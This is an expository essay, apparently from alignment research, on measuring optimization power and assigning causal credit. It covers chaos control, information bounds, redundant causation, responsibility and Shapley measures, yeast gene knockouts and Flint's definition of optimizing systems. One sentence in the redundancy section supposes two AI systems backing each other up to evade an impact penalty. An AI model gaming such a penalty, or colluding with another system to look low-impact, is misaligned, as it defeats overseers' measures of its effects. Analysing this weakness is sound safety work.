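Waiting for x to wander close can take a long time. Later in 1990, Troy Shinbrot and colleagues showed how to shorten the wait by choosing an early nudge whose amplified effect carries the state to the target. NASA's flight controllers had already exploited a similar sensitivity in the early 1980s, when they redirected ISEE-3, a spacecraft that monitored the solar wind, towards a comet. Modest engine burns set up a series of passes by the Moon, whose gravity changed the path much more than the burns did, and in September 1985 the spacecraft flew through the tail of comet Giacobini–Zinner. Random burns of the same size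 could also have changed its path greatly, but it would almost certainly have missed the comet.

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested weather control on Lorenz's three-equation model. A plot of the model's states looks like a butterfly's two wings. The state circles in one wing and crosses to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it in one wing.

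One simulation stood in for nature, and the controller could observe it only through measurements with random errors. The controller received these every 8 time steps and used them to update three forecasts, which it ran about 300 steps ahead, long enough for four circuits of a wing. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller nudged "nature" at each of the next seven steps. It set the direction of the nudges by comparing a forecast that crossed with one that didn't.

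Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps at each setting. With nudges of size 0.05, about 5% of the distance the state normally moved in one step, the state stayed in its wing in 39 of the 40 trials. Nudges of 0.02 succeeded in only two trials and nudges of 0.5 in only 21, so making the nudges larger did not remove the need to aim them. Forecasts shorter than two and a half circuits rarely worked at any nudge size, because they gave too little warning of a crossing.

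They also ran half of the substitution test. They report that nudges in random directions were "ineffective", but give no success rate. The other half needs no experiment, because nudges this small would have stayed small in a system that didn't amplify them.

In *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023) extended the method to another of Lorenz's simplified models, using small nudges to avoid extreme events. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) returned to the two-winged model with a controller that uses the whole set of forecasts instead of comparing just two. This controller needed smaller nudges and could work with shorter forecasts.

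Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, applied that controller to a simulated tropical cyclone. It removed water vapour from the air near the sea surface once an hour for 72 hours. The goal was to weaken the storm by raising the pressure at its centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. They tried six settings, each applying a stricter test than the last for which places were worth drying. All but the strictest weakened the storm.

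The treated area could be smaller than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with the roughly 100,000 that an earlier study of ocean cooling had required. Still, the intervention was much larger than a butterfly's flap. It removed about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air, equivalent to cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50%. Drying the air also weakens a storm by reducing its heat supply, so some of the benefit might remain if the controller picked places at random. Removing the same amount of vapour from random places would show how much of the benefit depended on targeting.

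Researchers looking for useful interventions have since moved to weather models that learn from data. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses these models because conventional simulations require too much computation for rapid, large-scale experiments.

### How much a measurement can buy

Touchette and Lloyd's letter sets a limit on what any controller can gain by looking. They measure uncertainty by its *entropy* in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 3 for a wheel with eight equally likely slots. An *open-loop* controller acts without looking at the system, while a *closed-loop* controller looks first. Their bound is

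$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

The left side is the uncertainty that a closed-loop controller removes. The first term on the right is the most that any of its available actions could remove if the controller didn't observe the system. The second, called *mutual information*, is the number of bits of information that the controller gains about the system. Each bit gained therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

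Their simplest example amounts to a coin under a cup, which the controller can leave alone or turn over. Without looking, it can't make heads more likely than tails. If it looks, it learns 1 bit and can ensure heads every time. If its view is wrong 10% of the time, it learns only 0.53 bits and removes only that much uncertainty. A controller that could also place the coin heads up, whatever its position, wouldn't need to look, and the first term would be 1 bit.

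In a chaotic system, the first term can be negative, because every available action lets uncertainty grow. For the doubling map, uncertainty grows by 1 bit per step, so a controller must gain at least 1 bit of information per step to stop this growth. For the logistic map at r = 3.7825, it grows by about 0.59 bits per step. Touchette and Lloyd calculate from this that the controller can't confine x to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its measurements. They tested the prediction at four targets with about 10,000 simulated trajectories, and the controlled intervals were slightly wider than the theoretical minimum.

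The bound limits uncertainty but does not rank outcomes from better to worse. A controller that always leaves the coin tails up removes just as much uncertainty as one that always leaves it heads up, and so does a brick jammed in a wheel. Touchette and Lloyd write that limiting entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions, which can rank some outcomes above others.

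### Optimization at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that an optimizer's influence, measured in bits, can only stay the same or shrink as it spreads through the world. He measures the bits of optimization applied to something by how far its probabilities differ from those in a reference case without the optimizer. The formula is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, where P gives the actual probabilities and Q the reference ones:

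$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If a marble could be in any of 16 slots and tilting the box confines it to 4, the tilt applies 2 bits.

Suppose an optimizer's action A affects the world only through a chain of events, M₁, then M₂, and so on. Only the optimizer differs between the actual and reference cases, so M₁ leads to M₂ by the same rule in both. Considering M₁ and M₂ together therefore reveals no more difference than M₁ does alone:

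$$D(M_1, M_2) = D(M_1)$$

We can also split the same total by starting from M₂:

$$D(M_1, M_2) = D(M_2) + D(M_1 \mid M_2)$$

The last term can't be negative, so D(M₂) can't exceed D(M₁). The same argument applies to every later link.

On the doubling map, someone who sets the 31st binary digit to 0 applies 1 bit of optimization. After 30 steps the optimization is still 1 bit, but the difference it makes has grown from half a billionth of the range to half the range. One step later the map discards the digit, and the bit is lost. This kind of amplifier increases the size of a difference without adding any optimization.

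This is compatible with Ashby's 15.6-bit selection from a 1-bit choice because the two use different reference cases. Wentworth would leave the secretary in place and randomize only the choice of plumber, which gives Green a probability of 1/2 and makes choosing him a 1-bit selection. The 15.6 bits come from comparing the secretary with someone who picks a number at random. The secretary's selecting is already part of Wentworth's reference case, so his theorem doesn't show that she selects nothing.

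The reference for the action also matters. Suppose a player wants every character in an online game to die at once, and the game accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, or 36 million per hour. If the reference is random input, the player can't use an hour of input to guarantee any result that had a probability below 2<sup>−36,000,000</sup>. But an abandoned game receives no input, and relative to a certainty of no input, pressing even one key counts as infinitely many bits, so the theorem is still true but no longer limits what the player can guarantee.

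When a chooser looks before acting, its actions alone can understate the optimization. A controller that sees the coin under the cup turns it over half the time, so a list of its actions looks like random tosses. By Wentworth's measure, the actions alone carry 0 bits, yet the coin ends up with 1. The theorem still holds, because the coin's final position depends on its starting position as well as on the action. The theorem must therefore be applied to the action and the starting position together, and the match between them contributes 1 bit.

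### Two buttons and a password

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Yudkowsky's measure seems to credit whoever presses the first button with far more optimization power, even though both are equally easy to press.

If the default is a random press of one of the buttons, the best world had a chance of 1/2, so choosing it scores 1 bit and choosing the taco scores 0. If the default is a world with no buttons, the best world might have had a chance of 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, and the same press appears to score 1,000 bits. The other 999 bits come from the existence of a button that can bring about the best world. If a coin flip replaced the person's choice, it would still bring about that world half the time, while a careful chooser with two ordinary buttons would almost never do so.

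A password raises the opposite puzzle, because a little knowledge seems to give a lot of control over the outcome. Touchette and Lloyd's bound suggests that one bit of observation can add at most one bit of optimization. Wentworth once conjectured this, measuring optimization by how many different results a system could reliably choose among. dr s (2023) explains in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that the conjecture fails in a world that contains locks.

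Suppose a machine will write any million-bit message into the world if the sender also enters the right 50-bit password. Someone who guesses the password will succeed about once in 2<sup>50</sup> tries, so on average they control around a billionth of a bit. Someone who has seen the password controls the full million bits, so 50 bits of observation add nearly a million bits of optimization.

Touchette and Lloyd's bound holds here because its first term covers the most favourable starting conditions as well as the actual ones. If the password happened to be the one entered, the machine would replace a million unknown bits with known ones without anyone having to look. So the right side of the inequality is about a million plus 50. If they had calculated the first term using only the actual probabilities of the passwords, the lock would have been a counterexample.

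Wentworth's theorem about distance also holds, since the sender must still type the million-bit message and the password only lets it through. A launch code has no message to go with it, so entering a 50-bit code applies at most 50 bits of optimization compared with random typing, even if the missiles destroy a continent. The person who knows the code can decide whether to launch the missiles, but can't choose where they go unless the system also accepts coordinates.

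Such power also depends on earlier preparation. A bank password is useless without a bank, and dr s shows that even an abstract lock needs preparation. In his model of a world that never destroys information, opening the lock uses up "fuel", which is bits that someone must have set to known values beforehand.

### Who gets the credit?

One can argue that the chooser does the optimizing because the target follows its preferences. Someone who knows what the chooser wants can predict which half the doubling map will reach, while knowing only the map doesn't help. This view works well for weather control, because nobody thinks the atmosphere was trying to weaken the cyclone. It seems less satisfactory for the two buttons, because it credits the person who presses the right one with only a single bit and doesn't explain how the best possible world came to be one press away.

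Another option is to credit the whole system. An introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's paper, for example, describes the true designer of a machine that learns from experience as the explicit designer together with the environment that sends the machine information. This often works best for predicting results, since neither the chooser nor the amplifier would achieve much alone. But it is hard to say where the system ends. Ashby's call to the plumber also depended on the telephone company and on whoever printed the directory. Once the system includes everything the result required, we can no longer ask which part did the optimizing.

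Crediting the builder makes sense of the buttons, because anyone who deliberately made a button for the best possible world must have already done nearly all the selecting. Ashby rejected a similar idea, that a machine selects only what its designer made it select. He replied that the designer and the machine select from different sets of options, so the machine's selection can be much larger. For example, the builder of the Homeostat didn't know which settings it would find.

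The builder's purpose may also differ from the user's. A bank installs a password to keep thieves out, so when a thief uses it to empty an account, the bank hasn't steered the money to the thief. Some amplifiers, such as the atmosphere, have no builder.

These disagreements are easier to settle if we ask whether each part rejected options because of where they led. The secretary gets most of the credit for reaching Green because she did this. The doubling map and the atmosphere get none, however necessary they were. The person at the two buttons gets credit for 1 bit, and whatever search produced the button gets credit for the other 999. If the button arose by accident, those 999 bits were luck.

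## How can a strong optimizer make almost no difference?

A selector can reject every bad option and still change nothing, because something else may already have secured its target. A *redundantly secured target* is an outcome that would still occur if we removed any one of its causes. The medical student who displaces an equally good applicant works toward such a target, as does a thermostat in a house with a second heating system.

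### Three ways to be unnecessary

Suppose a house has a thermostat set to 20°C. On a mild day, the house would stay at 20°C without any heating. The thermostat leaves the furnace off, so the house is exactly as warm as it would be with no heating system. The thermostat can still steer the temperature, because it would start the furnace if the house cooled.

Leaving the furnace off is also a choice, so one could instead compare the thermostat with a furnace that runs at random. The thermostat does better, because a random furnace would often overheat the house. But we would then be crediting the thermostat with avoiding a problem that only the heating system could have created.

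Suppose it is winter, and a house has a main heating system and a standby, each with its own thermostat and furnace. The standby starts only if the temperature falls just below 20°C. The main thermostat optimizes all day, switching its furnace on and off as the house cools and warms, and that furnace supplies all the heat. Yet the house would be almost exactly as warm without the main system, because the standby would take over.

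Removing the standby would make no difference either, as long as the main system works. But the standby has never heated the house, so its ability to optimize the temperature has gone unused. Until the main system fails, an empty plastic box on the wall would have the same effect. To tell the standby from the box, someone would have to switch off the main system on a cold day, because on a mild day the house would stay warm in either case.

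Besides removing an optimizer, we can change its target and see whether the outcome follows. Lewis's 1973 paper *Causation* describes control as a double dependence, in which the outcome depends on what I do and what I do depends on which outcome I want. If someone turns the main thermostat up to 23°C, the house warms to 23°C, because the standby can only add heat. If they turn it down to 17°C, the house cools only until the standby starts, at about 20°C. The main dial therefore controls the temperature in one direction only, even though removing the whole main system would change almost nothing.

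### Two thermostats that sometimes fail

Real controllers break down, so redundancy comes in degrees. Suppose that with either of two thermostats working alone, the house would miss its target temperature on 1% of days. With neither, it would miss on 90% of days, because the weather happens to suit on only one day in ten. If the thermostats fail independently and the house misses its target only when both fail, the chance of a miss with both installed is

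$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01\%$$

| Thermostats in the house | Chance of missing the target | Missed days in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.01% | 1 |
| One | 1% | 100 |
| None | 90% | 9,000 |

Removing one thermostat raises the chance of a miss by 0.99 percentage points, and removing both raises it by 89.99. The two separate effects add up to only 1.98 points, so anyone who tested the thermostats one at a time would underestimate their combined effect by 88 points.

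With the chooser and the doubling map, the separate losses instead added up to more than the total. Removing parts one at a time double-counts those that need each other and barely counts those that can replace each other.

Yudkowsky's measure depends just as heavily on what the baseline includes. If the baseline is an unheated house, the chance of the right temperature is 10%, so reaching it scores about 3.3 bits. If the baseline includes the other thermostat, the chance is 99%, so reaching it scores about 0.014 bits.

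Whether one thermostat makes "almost no difference" also depends on how bad a miss is. Removing it makes misses 100 times as common, which hardly matters if a miss means wearing a jumper but matters a great deal in a hospital nursery.

The independence assumption matters too. Suppose half of each thermostat's failures come from power cuts, which disable both at once. Both then fail together on about 0.5% of days, or 50 days in 10,000 instead of 1. Removing one would only double the number of misses, because neither thermostat can cover for the other during a power cut.

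Two AI systems that back each other up could exploit an impact penalty in the same way, since each would seem to have little impact as long as the baseline included the other.

### Overdetermination and preemption

The simple counterfactual test of causation asks only whether the effect would have happened anyway, so it fails when causes are redundant. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Andreas and Günther point out in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that the test counts neither throw as a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it, though nobody wants to say that the shattering had no cause.

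Lewis set these symmetrical cases aside in a footnote because he had no firm opinions about them. He did try to solve *preemption*, in which one potential cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first hadn't. Here most people agree about which one was the cause, but the simple test still gives the wrong answer.

His solution was to look for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. Suppose the main thermostat lights a flame in its furnace and simultaneously locks the standby off. If the flame had failed, the standby would still have been locked and the house would have gone cold, so the warmth depends on the flame. The flame in turn depends on the thermostat. This chain makes the thermostat a cause of the warmth, even though without it the standby would have been unlocked and would have heated the house.

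The solution no longer works if we remove the lock. The standby now monitors the room and can start whenever the main system fails, so the warmth doesn't depend on any single step in the chain. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* describes the same problem with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives a split second before Billy's and shatters the bottle, but if her rock had vanished at any point in its flight, Billy's would have shattered it instead.

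Hall rejects the idea that what makes Suzy's throw the cause is its effect on exactly when and how the bottle shatters. He uses an example from the philosopher Steve Yablo, in which Billy now throws a "Smart Rock" with a computer, sensors and a propulsion system. Its instructions specify the moment of the shattering and every detail of how the bottle breaks. Suzy's throw happens to match them, so the Smart Rock doesn't intervene. If her rock had strayed at all, the Smart Rock would have intervened and produced an identical result.

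Suzy's throw still shatters the bottle, although it makes no difference even to the details. The Smart Rock is the opposite case, a very powerful optimizer that does nothing. Lewis himself later wrote in *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004) that redundant causation obviously defeats the simplest counterfactual analysis.

Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two relations. *Dependence* means the effect would not have happened without the cause. *Production* means the cause helps to bring the effect about. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, but the shattering doesn't depend on it.

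Hall also gives an example of dependence without production. Suzy is flying a bomber to a target, and Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy fighter that would otherwise have destroyed her plane. The fight happens hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never knows about it. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no physical process runs from the shot to the bombing. Hall reports that people disagree about whether the shot was a cause.

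A system is optimizing now, rather than merely able to, if it is choosing its present actions for where they lead. Checking whether a skilled system produces the outcome gives the right answer for the two heating systems, but not for Billy the pilot. He fired to protect the mission, so his choice steered events toward the bombing without producing it. Producing an outcome doesn't require optimization either, since a falling rock can break a bottle without steering toward anything.

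Philosophers haven't agreed on a repair. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the method counterfactual theories use to handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong answers for double prevention, as in Billy's case, and for switches. A switch might send a train along either of two tracks that later rejoin, so it determines the route but not the destination. McDonnell, in *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, instead takes overdetermination as a sign that philosophers have confused asking for everything that contributed to an outcome with asking only for the contributions relevant to a particular interest.

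### Measuring a share of the credit

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no test with a number. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on the part in question. If the smallest such number is k, the part's *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A part that isn't a cause at all scores 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of the others had switched sides, the vote would have been 6–5, and one more switch would have reversed it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1. At 1,001–0, it would be 1/501.

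*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure agrees, at least qualitatively, with how people assign responsibility. Engineers can also use it to assess how well a system tolerates faults. If a part scores 1/3, the system can survive any two simultaneous failures. Making an outcome more secure therefore lowers the responsibility of each part that secures it.

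The score can depend on how we describe the situation, even when everyone agrees about what happened. Chockler and Halpern's simplest model of the bottle records only who threw and whether it shattered. In that model Suzy scores 1/2, because the shattering depends on her throw only if Billy doesn't throw. A better model also records whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit it, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw with no other change, so she scores 1.

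But keeping that fact fixed means imagining a case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy, a perfect shot, misses. If we rule this case out as unreasonable, Suzy's score goes back to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes into account which events are normal.

Another problem is that the measure counts changes without weighting them by how likely they are. If two thermostats are heating a house together and either would be enough, each scores 1/2, whether its partner fails once a week or once in a million years. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* does include probabilities. It is the average responsibility that someone should expect before acting. In their example, only one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The shooter with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others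 have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Averaging does little for the thermostats. If one of them works and its partner fails 1% of the time, the expected responsibility of the working one is

$$0.99 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.01 \times 1 = 0.505$$

With a partner that never failed, it would be 0.5. The averages are almost the same, although removing the thermostat does no harm in one house and sometimes leaves the other cold.

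These scores also don't measure whether anyone aimed at the outcome. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so in the 6–5 vote, someone who voted with the majority by mistake scores 1, like everyone else in the majority.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides up the total effect so that the shares always add up. Imagine installing the parts one by one, and record how much each part improves the result when it arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival. For n parts, where v(S) is the result that a set of parts S achieves, part i receives

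$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{earlier parts and } i) - v(\text{earlier parts})\big]$$

If either of two perfect controllers is enough on its own, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets an average credit of 1/2. With the less reliable thermostats, the first one added lowers the chance of a miss by 89 percentage points and the second lowers it by another 0.99, so each gets an average of 44.995 points. These shares add up to the full 89.99 points, including the 88 left out when the thermostats are removed one at a time.

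But we can't tell from a part's Shapley value what would happen if we removed it. The chooser and the doubling map achieve nothing alone and 1 bit together, so whichever is added second contributes the whole bit, and each again receives half. A pair in which either part is enough therefore gets the same scores as a pair in which both are essential. A standby that has never run also receives as much as the furnace that has heated the house all winter, because the calculation depends on what each set of parts could achieve, not on which part did the heating.

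| Pair | Loss if one is removed | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act, and either is enough | None | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both act, and both are essential | Everything | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| One acts while the other stands by | None | 1/2 or 1 for the one that acts, 0 for the standby | 1/2 each |

The shares also depend on the number of parts. Installing a third perfect controller would reduce each existing controller's share from 1/2 to 1/3, even if the new one never left standby and the other two behaved as before. This may be acceptable when three owners are splitting a bill, but it isn't a good measure of how skilfully the first controller steers.

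### Yeast with missing genes

Biologists have run removal tests on a large scale in baker's yeast. In 2002 a group of laboratories released about 5,000 strains, each missing a different gene. About 80% of the deletions have no obvious effect in *rich medium*, a broth with plentiful nutrients. More sensitive tests find more effects, but *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation* (Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren, 2017) still reports that 66% of deletions cause no growth defect in a single condition. Most yeast genes therefore seem dispensable when tested in only one environment.

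Hillenmeyer and colleagues (2008) tested the strains in 1,144 experiments with different chemicals and other stresses. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) combined 14,495 sets of measurements from 531 studies. Almost every gene had a strong effect in at least one test, meaning that the strain without it differed from the most typical strain by more than three standard deviations. But for the median gene, the effect was strong in only 0.6% of tests.

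Some of these effects could be noise. If the measurements followed a bell curve, about 0.27% would pass the threshold by chance, so a gene with no effect would probably pass at least once in thousands of tests. Repeated experiments are better evidence. Turco and colleagues compared eight tests of growth on glycerol, a food that yeast can use only by respiration. On average, 71% of the strains that did badly in one test also did badly in at least five of the eight.

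Yeast's genes for making tryptophan, an amino acid it needs, show how changing the environment can reveal redundancy. A yeast cell can make its own tryptophan or import it, so a strain that can't make it may still grow well in a medium that supplies it. But these strains grow poorly in the cold or under high pressure, when cells have less of the main protein that imports tryptophan and so depend more on making their own. Turco and colleagues also found that strains with defects in making tryptophan or its precursor were sensitive to 1,138 chemicals, and they suggest that these chemicals interfere with how cells import or use tryptophan.

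Deleting a gene can also have no effect because its function isn't needed at the time. A gene for digesting a particular sugar is useless when that sugar is absent, just as a thermostat makes no difference on a mild day. Amini and colleagues conclude that this dependence on growth conditions explains more of the missing effects than backups do.

Researchers can delete genes in pairs to look for backups directly. *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast* compares single and double deletions for 201 pairs of duplicate genes in rich medium, and finds evidence that many can compensate for each other's loss. The researchers excluded 32 pairs in which deleting one gene alone was already known to kill the cell, and note that this may make redundancy seem more common than it is.

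A few genes behave like the standby furnace. According to *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion*, deleting one gene of a pair can cause the cell to make more of the other's protein. This happens almost only when the cell needs their shared function to grow in its current conditions. For genes that help make an amino acid, adding that amino acid to the medium stops the response.

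Which genes back each other up can change with the environment. *Genetic interaction profiles of regulatory kinases differ between environmental conditions* compares yeast given limited or no nutrients with earlier results from yeast in rich medium. Neither the growth effects of deletions nor how pairs of deletions combined correlated significantly between the two. The laboratory methods also differed, so the environment may not explain all of the disagreement.

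Removing a part in one environment can show that it is unnecessary there, but gives little evidence about whether it has a function elsewhere. Testing every possibility is impractical. There are about 12.5 million pairs among 5,000 genes, so testing each pair in 1,144 conditions would take about 14 billion experiments, and testing groups of three would take even more.

### A thermostat that looks useless

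Removing a redundant thermostat makes little difference, even though the thermostat works well. A thermostat can also look useless in records of its behavior even though removing it would make a large difference.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller that works like a thermostat with adjustable heating. It follows two equations:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D$$

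Here P is the temperature, R is the target, O is the heating's output, and D is everything else that affects the temperature, such as the weather. O increases while the room is too cold and decreases while it is too warm, and k sets how quickly O responds. Kennaway kept R fixed, let D drift at random, and chose a k large enough for the controller to correct an error about 100 times faster than D changed.

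The heating and the weather both affect the temperature, and the controller gets information about the weather only by measuring the temperature. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation with temperature was 0.002 for heating and 0.043 for weather, both too small to distinguish from zero. The correlation between heating and weather was −0.999. Someone who knew only these figures might wrongly conclude that neither the heating nor the weather affects the temperature, and that the heating responds directly to the weather.

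The heating cancels almost every change the weather would have caused, so the temperature has almost no variation for anything to correlate with. Without the controller, the temperature would follow D and vary about 23 times as much.

Collecting more data wouldn't help. Methods for inferring causes from correlations generally assume *faithfulness*, which means roughly that if one thing affects another, the two will be correlated except in rare cases where separate effects happen to cancel. Kennaway points out that this cancellation is routine in controllers, because they work by cancelling effects.

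The heating and the weather add up exactly to the temperature, but nobody can measure every influence on a room. When Kennaway left a tenth of the variation in D unmeasured, the correlation between temperature and the sum of the heating and the measured disturbances was only 0.13. The unmeasured part varied about seven times as much as the temperature, which hid the connection. Better control would make the temperature vary even less and weaken the correlation further.

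An experiment can also mislead someone who doesn't know that a controller is there. Kennaway notes that a candle placed near a room thermostat seems to cool the rest of the room, because the thermostat turns down the heating. An experimenter who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a sensor that detects candles.

A better method is to disturb a variable on purpose and see whether it changes as much as expected. If it hardly moves, the investigator looks for something that offset the disturbance, such as a furnace that ran longer when someone opened a window. The disturbance must be small enough for the controller to handle. Kennaway calls this the Test for the Controlled Variable. Under this test, robustness is a possible sign of a target.

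Even this test can't show whether the controller has a backup. Two houses could have the same weather and the same main heating system, but only one might also have a standby. As long as the main systems work, the standby never runs, and both houses produce the same records. Opening a window in each house makes both furnaces run longer by the same amount. But if someone switches off the main systems on a cold day, only the house with the standby stays warm.

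## Does reaching the same outcome despite disturbances show that a system has a target?

In Kennaway's test, a variable that hardly moves when someone disturbs it may have a controller. More generally, we could say that a system has a target if it keeps reaching the same outcome when we disturb it. This test seems to avoid two earlier difficulties, because we don't have to imagine the world without the system or rank outcomes in advance.

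### Sommerhoff and Nagel

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff tried to define purposeful behaviour without referring to minds, and his central idea was *directive correlation*. Suppose a radar-guided gun is tracking a plane. The plane's current course affects both where the plane will be in a few seconds and where the gun will point. The gun hits only if the two match, so an aim that suits one course would miss on another. In Sommerhoff's terms, the gun's aim and the plane's position are directively correlated with respect to a hit. The more courses this holds for, the more adaptable the gun is.

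The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his view, a system is goal-directed toward some state if, when a change in one variable would end that state, other variables change to compensate. When the air gets colder, for example, a person shivers and the blood vessels in their skin narrow, so their body temperature hardly changes. Nagel also required the variables to be independent, meaning that any combination of their values is possible at a given moment. This seems to exclude a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl, because the marble's position alone determines the force that pushes it back.

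### Flint's definition

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) drops the requirement for separate compensating variables. It defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*. The system must keep doing so despite *perturbations*, or disturbances along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess x:

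$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2)$$

If x starts at 1, the first step moves it to 1.004, and later steps gradually raise it to about 1.4142. If someone overwrites x with 3 while the program is running, the next step moves it to 2.916, and later steps lower it to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

The target set here contains the states in which the computer's memory holds 1.4142. The basin is harder to specify. It excludes some first guesses, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to −1.4142, and a guess of 100 leads to about −3,899 and then to numbers ever further from zero. The essay notes elsewhere that every basin has an edge, and that a system pushed beyond it no longer moves toward its old target.

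A review posted below the essay points out that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin only gives it a new starting point, from which it moves toward the target. Without that clause, the definition describes what mathematicians call an *attractor*, a connection that Flint acknowledges.

The clause is still a useful reminder to ask which disturbances a system can survive. The square-root program recovers if someone changes x, but not if someone scrambles its code. Flint therefore treats robustness as a matter of degree that depends on how many aspects of the system we can disturb and by how much. A team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint is robust in many ways. For example, if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

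Billiard balls fail the test, because moving one while they are in motion changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. But these results depend on what we count as part of the system. One reader of the essay observed that if we include the slight drag of the upper atmosphere, a satellite reliably ends up as wreckage on the ground. If we add thrusters that correct its orbit, it returns to that orbit, and the drag becomes a disturbance.

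Yudkowsky measures how improbable a result was, whereas Flint tests whether the system would reach it again. The scatterer, which spins the wheel of eight slots at random, sometimes scores 3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure by luck, but it fails Flint's test because another spin could end anywhere. The steerer passes because it brings the wheel to slot 1 from every other slot. Unfortunately, the brick that always stops the wheel at slot 5 also passes.

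### Patterns in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) makes two of Flint's ideas, robustness and retargetability, more precise. It uses John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules are deterministic, and they don't mark where an agent ends and its environment begins.

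Krakovna and Kumar draw that boundary themselves. They take a pattern p, such as a small group of live cells, and place it in a context c, which is the rest of the board. They write the combined board as c(p). The target is a set of boards P, and the possible disturbances form a set of contexts C. The pattern is *robust* for P within C if

$$\text{for every } c \in C, \text{ the board starting from } c(p) \text{ eventually enters } P$$

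All disturbances must be on the board from the beginning, but they can take effect later. A *glider*, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally, might start far away and hit the pattern after 100 steps.

The authors compare four patterns with physical examples from Flint's essay:

| Pattern | Behavior | Physical comparison | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stays still, but a live cell placed beside it can destroy it | Bottle cap | No |
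| Glider | Does not return to its path after a collision | Satellite | No |
| Eater | Absorbs gliders that arrive along a suitable path, and recovers | Ball in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Moves around and absorbs other patterns | Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes |

Even the block has a little robustness. If we delete one of its four cells, the cell comes back at the next step because it has three live neighbors. A pattern looks more like an optimizing system as C gets larger and P gets smaller, but Krakovna and Kumar leave open how to measure the size of either. P must have some limit, because every pattern is robust in all contexts if P is the set of boards that contain that pattern at the start. The starting board is already in that set.

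At first the authors counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because if someone adds a few isolated live cells, they die and the board is empty again. They then realized that every finite pattern would qualify in the same way. For example, a lone cell placed far from a glider also dies, leaving the board as it would have been without that cell. They withdrew the example because a definition that includes every finite pattern isn't very interesting.

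A commenter on the article preferred to keep the example and separate the parts that don't interact. Suppose two planets 20 light-years away are about to collide. They will collide whatever people on Earth do, so a universe containing the planets and the people is an optimizing system for that collision, but the people don't affect it.

We can apply the same idea to the board by removing the pattern. The isolated cells would die without the glider, so the glider isn't responsible for clearing them. Without the eater, however, an approaching glider would keep travelling forever. This distinguishes the two cases, but it relies on a baseline without the pattern, which the robustness test had seemed to make unnecessary.

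### How far a disturbance spreads

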